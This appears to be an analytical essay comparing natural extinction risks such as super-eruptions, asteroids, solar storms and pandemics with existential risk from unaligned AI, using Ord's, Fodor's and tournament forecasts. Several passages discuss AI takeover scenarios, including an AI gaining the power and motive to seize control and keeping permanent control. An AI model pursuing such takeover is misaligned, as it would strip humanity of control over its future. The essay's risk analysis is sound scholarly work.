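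New evidence suggests a much milder effect in eastern Africa. Park, Lane and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, studied mud from Lake Chala, on the Kenya-Tanzania border. Each year a dark layer settles on the lake bed, followed by a light one made mostly of algae that bloom in the cool dry season. The light layer just above the Toba ash is thick, which suggests that the surface cooled and the water mixed unusually deeply. But similar layers formed in later decades, and the eruption's effects lasted no more than about 18 months. The team estimated that the cooling was under 1°C, with a best estimate of about 0.5°C for the maximum, and concluded that Toba probably had little effect on people in Africa.

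The archaeological evidence from Asia is mixed. *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago* (Clarkson, Harris and colleagues, 2020) reports that people lived in northern India both before and after the eruption. In south-east Arabia, archaeologists have found a gap in occupation between 80,000 and 60,000 years ago, and *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* suggests that Toba may have helped to wipe out the local population. But it is hard to blame a 20,000-year gap on one eruption, especially if the climate recovered as quickly there as it did at Lake Chala.

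Toba therefore probably killed only a small share of humanity, but a similar eruption could be much deadlier today because modern populations depend on a few staple crops, and cooling shortens the growing season. The 1815 eruption of Tambora, which was just below magnitude 7, cooled the world by about 1°C and contributed to crop failures and famine in Europe, the United States and China. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* warns that a super-eruption could cut harvests by more than the world's food stores could replace. The mild cooling at Lake Chala is also a poor guide to conditions on northern farmland. Park and colleagues found that Toba erupted in the northern winter, when winds would have carried more of the droplets into the Northern Hemisphere.

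Even a famine that killed billions could leave many survivors, and Ord says it is unclear how a super-eruption could cause extinction. He puts the chance of a super-eruption in the next century at about 1 in 200 and the existential risk from super-eruptions in that period at about 1 in 10,000, which implies that about one super-eruption in 50 would cause an existential catastrophe. If he is wrong about human resilience, the risk could be at most 50 times higher, which would mean that every super-eruption caused an existential catastrophe.

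### Collapse without extinction

A high risk of collapse is compatible with a low risk of extinction. Suppose natural hazards had a 5% chance per century of making civilisation collapse, and one collapse in 1,000 led to extinction. The extinction risk would be 0.005% per century, far below the 0.1% ceiling from the survival record. It would reach that ceiling if one collapse in 50 led to extinction. A world without subsistence farmers would be more dangerous mainly because a larger share of collapses might lead to extinction.

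The frequency of events also limits the risk of collapse. Asteroids at least 1 km across hit so rarely that they could cause a collapse in at most 0.02% of centuries. Baum suggests that modern civilisation could face a large risk from asteroid impacts that early humans survived, but that could be true only if much smaller asteroids could cause a collapse. Magnitude 7 eruptions and solar storms are far more frequent, so the limit on their risk is much higher.

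Because Ord's ranking counts permanent collapse as well as extinction, this could mean that natural hazards deserve a higher place in it even if the survival bound on extinction is correct.

To compare collapse with extinction, Baum gives each catastrophe a weight, w:

w = expected long-term value lost through the catastrophe ÷ expected long-term value lost through extinction

A weight of 1 means the catastrophe is as bad as extinction in the long run, and a weight near 0 means its long-term harm is negligible. Similarly, Ord says that a disaster that halved humanity's chance of reaching its potential would be half as bad as an existential catastrophe. A 5% risk of collapse would be as serious as a 2.5% risk of extinction if the weight were 0.5, and as serious as a 0.005% risk if it were 0.001. For someone who cares only about the near future, the weight depends on the immediate harm, so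 a disaster that killed half of humanity would have a weight of about 0.5 even if the survivors recovered fully.

The right weight depends largely on whether survivors could rebuild. Ord argued in the interview that a world reduced to a billion people could at least return to the level of development it had when the population was last that size, and probably go further, because people would still understand many later technologies. Wiblin objected that a billion people might be too few to support the specialised research and factories needed for microprocessors. Ord agreed that a population of, say, ten would be too small, but he doubted that falling to a billion would greatly reduce humanity's long-term prospects. Baum reports that a more detailed analysis he co-wrote in 2019 was less optimistic about survivors.

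Baum also cites a proposal that solar storms could make recovery fail repeatedly, because a storm every few centuries might destroy each new electrical civilisation before its people had protected their grid or settled other planets. This would require a single storm to destroy a civilisation, which current research on blackouts doesn't suggest. But no advanced global civilisation has ever collapsed, so w can't be estimated from past recoveries, and Baum thinks it may be a mistake to assume that w is close to either 0 or 1.

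## How far would vulnerability have to rise for natural risk to rival AI risk?

A natural hazard can become much more dangerous and still pose far less risk than AI. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put the minimum increase needed for natural disease to reach a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of extinction at 14 to 870 times, depending on the upper limit used for natural extinction risk. With a limit of 1 in 87,000 a year, the minimum is 87 times.

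Nearly the same factors apply to AI. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI (roughly, AI whose goals conflict with human values) at 1 in 10 over the next century. If the yearly rate, λ, were constant, e^(−100λ) would equal 0.9, which makes λ about 1 in 950. For any chance p over T years, and a ceiling of μ a year on the old natural risk, the factor needed is

A = −ln(1 − p) / (T × μ)

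For Ord's AI estimate, this gives factors of about 15, 92 and 915 under the three ceilings. The constant rate is only for comparison. In 2020 Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he did not expect an AI catastrophe the next year but thought one could well happen within a hundred years.

### Ord's ranking

The table gives Ord's estimates from *The Precipice*. Wiblin read out most of them in the interview, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a post reviewing the figures, gives others. The last column divides Ord's AI estimate by his estimate for each risk.

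| Source of existential catastrophe | Chance in the next century | Increase needed to match AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1 billion | 100 million times |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1 million | 100,000 times |
| Super-eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 times |
| All natural risks, without pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 times |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 times |
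| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 100 times |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 100 times |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 100 times |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 5 times |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3 times |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3 times |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | – |

By Ord's estimates, AI is 1,000 times as dangerous as all natural hazards together. Moving pandemics into the natural category would double the natural total and cut the ratio to 500. Ord says each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 110 to 9,000. The reviewer finds even that range surprisingly narrow for such an uncertain subject.

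These are chances of existential catastrophe, which includes a collapse or dystopia that humanity never escapes. A future in which people lived under an AI's permanent control could count. The survival ceilings cover only extinction, so the factors of 15 to 915 compare a broad measure of AI risk with a narrow measure of natural risk. If only half of Ord's AI catastrophes were extinctions, the factors would fall to about 7, 45 and 446. Including permanent collapse on the natural side would narrow the gap further, and the survival record puts no limit on how far. But the review post notes that Ord's AI figure may leave out some dangers, such as people deliberately misusing a powerful system. In that case, the total AI risk would be higher and the gap wider.

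### Which risks could grow that much?

The factors are minimums because they start from the highest natural risk that the survival record allows, and the true risk may be much lower. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite one fossil estimate of 0.4 extinctions per million species-years for mammals. If that were humanity's natural rate, it would have to rise about 2,600-fold to match Ord's AI estimate. Humans may be safer than a typical mammal because of their large population, wide range and varied diet. The ceilings also cover all natural hazards combined. If disease made up a tenth of the old risk, disease risk would have to grow by ten times these factors to match AI risk by itself. The factor of 915 is the least reliable of the three because it depends on the record of the whole genus *Homo*.

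Large asteroid impacts and super-eruptions are too rare to match Ord's estimate of AI risk, however vulnerable we become. Even a hazard that was certain to kill everyone would have to strike about once every 950 years to match that estimate, and both of these are far less frequent.

Solar storms and pandemics are frequent enough to rival AI risk if enough of them were fatal to humanity. For solar storms, the share that would have to be fatal is a more useful measure than the increase in vulnerability. The storms posed almost no extinction risk before people had electrical equipment, so even a tiny risk today would be an enormous multiple of the old one. If a storm on the scale of the Carrington event happens every 100 to 500 years, between about a tenth and a half of such storms would have to end humanity to match Ord's estimate of AI risk. If pandemics as deadly as COVID-19 have a 2–3% chance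 of happening each year, as Madhav and colleagues estimated, roughly one in 20 to 30 would have to do so.

Those shares look far too high. Humanity's survival since 1950 is weak evidence against them, because only a few such events have happened since then. The worst pandemics in history are better evidence, because even they fell far short of killing everyone.

### Is the added risk still natural?

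Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also have a second reply. If human activity raises a natural risk to more than twice their ceiling, they argue, most of that risk must come from human circumstances. Suppose the old risk was b, which was no higher than the ceiling B, and today's risk is r. Modern conditions have added r − b, so their share of today's risk is

(r − b) / r = 1 − b/r

When r is more than 2B, b/r is less than half, so modern conditions account for more than half of the risk. At 15 times the ceiling, they account for at least 93%.

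The arithmetic is correct, but it mostly changes how the risk is classified. Someone who fears that travel has made pandemics a threat to the species would be just as worried after learning that the threat is classed as mainly anthropogenic.

The split is also less meaningful than it looks, because subtraction can't divide a risk between a hazard and a vulnerability when the disaster requires both. Suppose a solar storm could now end humanity by destroying power grids. Without the grids there would be no such risk, so by this method all of it is anthropogenic. But there would be no risk without the storm either, so by the same method all of it could be natural.

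The reply supports the claim that people now face more danger from conditions they have created than from nature alone. But it gives no reason to rank AI above pandemics, because relabelling a pandemic as anthropogenic doesn't change the risk from AI.

Baum goes further and says one could make a case for abandoning the distinction. People are part of nature, and their actions affect every stage of a "natural" disaster. They could deflect an asteroid, build refuges from its effects, or make the economy better able to cope with the damage. Human activity can also delay a natural hazard. Civilisation has never lived through an ice age, and a new one might threaten it, but researchers expect greenhouse gas emissions to prolong the present warm period by 30,000 to 500,000 years.

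Ord agrees that the boundary is partly arbitrary, since everything is natural at some level. The disagreement is mainly about whether it is useful to draw the line where he does, at the point where the survival argument stops working.

A charity dividing its money between AI and natural hazards can use Ord's categories to give asteroids and eruptions a low priority without studying every scenario, then assess pandemics separately. But it might overlook a case that falls between categories, such as a solar storm that sets off a nuclear war. With Baum's approach, it would compare whole scenarios, including the condition of the power grid or the food supply. That would catch more of the mixed cases, but the charity would need a probability for each scenario, and Baum leaves most of them unquantified.

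Either way, the charity also needs to know how much its money would reduce each risk. Halving a natural risk of 1 in 10,000 lowers the chance of catastrophe by as much as cutting a 1 in 10 risk from AI by one part in 2,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think work on natural risks may still be worth its cost, because extinction would prevent all future generations from existing. But they think limited money may do more good against human-made risks.

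Some projects don't require choosing between natural and engineered risks. In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord recommends cleaner indoor air and genetic sequencing of samples from sources such as waste water. Both would help against new pathogens, whether natural or engineered.

### Where the AI estimate comes from

The survival bound shows that natural extinction risk has been low, but it provides no evidence that AI risk is high. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the argument "doesn't show that the anthropogenic risks are high". Someone who thinks asteroids and AI are both very dangerous should lower their estimate for asteroids on learning that humanity has survived 2,000 centuries, but there is no similar record for AI. Ord added that survival might even be slight evidence against anthropogenic risks, since it may partly reflect human resilience.

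Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that assessing anthropogenic risk "relies far more on speculation". Their main example is nuclear war. John F. Kennedy put the chance of one during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If a nuclear war had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity, his lower estimate implies an extinction risk of 1 in 3,000 that year, more than four times their highest upper bound on annual natural risk. They mention AI only as a possible future danger and urge caution about dismissing it.

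The figure of 1 in 10 is therefore Ord's own judgement. He told Wiblin and colleagues that readers of his book needn't feel they have to accept his numbers. James Fodor, a critic of the book, objects that the numbers can't be checked because Ord doesn't explain how he reached them.

Fodor instead multiplies the chances of four steps. He gives a 50% chance that AI able to outperform people at essentially everything arrives within a century, then 10% each that it gains the power to take over, that it has a reason to, and that it causes extinction or keeps control permanently. The result is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or 0.05%, which is 200 times lower than Ord's estimate. (Hadshar, who compares published estimates in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists it as 0.0005%, apparently by mistake.)

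Fodor argues that intelligence alone does not bring power. Hitler and Stalin, for example, rose by using political skill and taking over existing institutions. Fodor also thinks that Ord assumes a particular kind of AI, one that tries to maximise a reward, and that an AI in control might later change its goals.

Fodor's method is easier to check than Ord's, but the answer is very sensitive to the inputs. One commenter gave a 10% chance that AI systems would together have both the motive and the ability to take over, and a 99% chance that they would then stay in control. With an 80% chance of sufficiently advanced AI, the total risk is about 8%. Part of Fodor's case is also out of date. He doubted that methods that worked in games would succeed at tasks with no clear score, and language models now do many such tasks.

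### How the factor changes with other forecasts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people between June and October 2022. About half were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting near-term events, and the rest were experts. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. In the tournament, extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive.

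The next table applies the formula to these estimates, counting 78 years for the tournament forecasts and 100 for the others.

| Estimate of AI risk | Chance | Factor at 1 in 14,000 a year | Factor at 1 in 87,000 a year | Factor at 1 in 870,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 10% | 15 | 92 | 915 |
| Tournament AI experts, extinction | 3% | 6 | 34 | 340 |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.38% | 0.7 | 4 | 42 |
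| Fodor, existential catastrophe | 0.05% | 0.07 | 0.4 | 4 |

A factor below 1 means natural risk could exceed AI risk without a rise in vulnerability. If Fodor is right about AI, 200,000 years of survival is not enough to show that AI is the greater danger. Even with the superforecasters' estimate, a fourfold rise from the upper bound of 1 in 87,000 would make natural risk equal to AI risk.

By the superforecasters' estimates, AI is still about 88 times as dangerous as nature, because they put non-anthropogenic extinction risk at 0.0043% by 2100, far below the ceilings. The length of humanity's survival can't establish a natural risk that low, so their estimate needs support from other evidence, such as how rarely large asteroids strike.

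The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its AI forecasts are old. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters raised their median to 1% when asked to assume that, by 2070, there would be AI that could replace human labour cheaply or change the world as profoundly as that would. If natural risk were at the ceiling of 1 in 87,000, vulnerability would then have to rise by a factor of about 11 to match AI risk. AI experts gave 6% on the same assumption, which would raise the factor to about 69.

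More recent evidence hasn't settled the matter. In his 2024 talk, Ord said that none of his estimates had moved far. On AI, he thought that competition between companies had made things worse, that governments had begun to take the danger seriously, and that the shift to language models had both good and bad effects. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for a 2024 paper. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad.

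Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion during the tournament did little to change either side's views. Yet Hadshar found that both groups gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks.

Williams, in a post on the tournament's biological forecasts, reports that teams often put the historical chance of a disease killing more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3–0.35% a year. That rate would imply a 20–24% chance of such a pandemic by 2100. The median forecasts were lower, which suggests that most forecasters thought better medicine and public health outweighed the dangers of travel, changing land use and ageing populations. But they were comparing the present with recorded history, when trade already connected distant cities, not with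 the much longer period when people lived in scattered bands.

The gap between AI risk and natural pandemic risk also depends heavily on whether the outcome is extinction or a lesser catastrophe. Superforecasters thought AI about 210 times as likely as a natural pathogen to cause extinction by 2100 (0.38% against 0.0018%). For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, their estimates were 2.13% for AI and 1% for natural pathogens. On those estimates, the natural risk of such a catastrophe would only have to about double to match the risk from AI.
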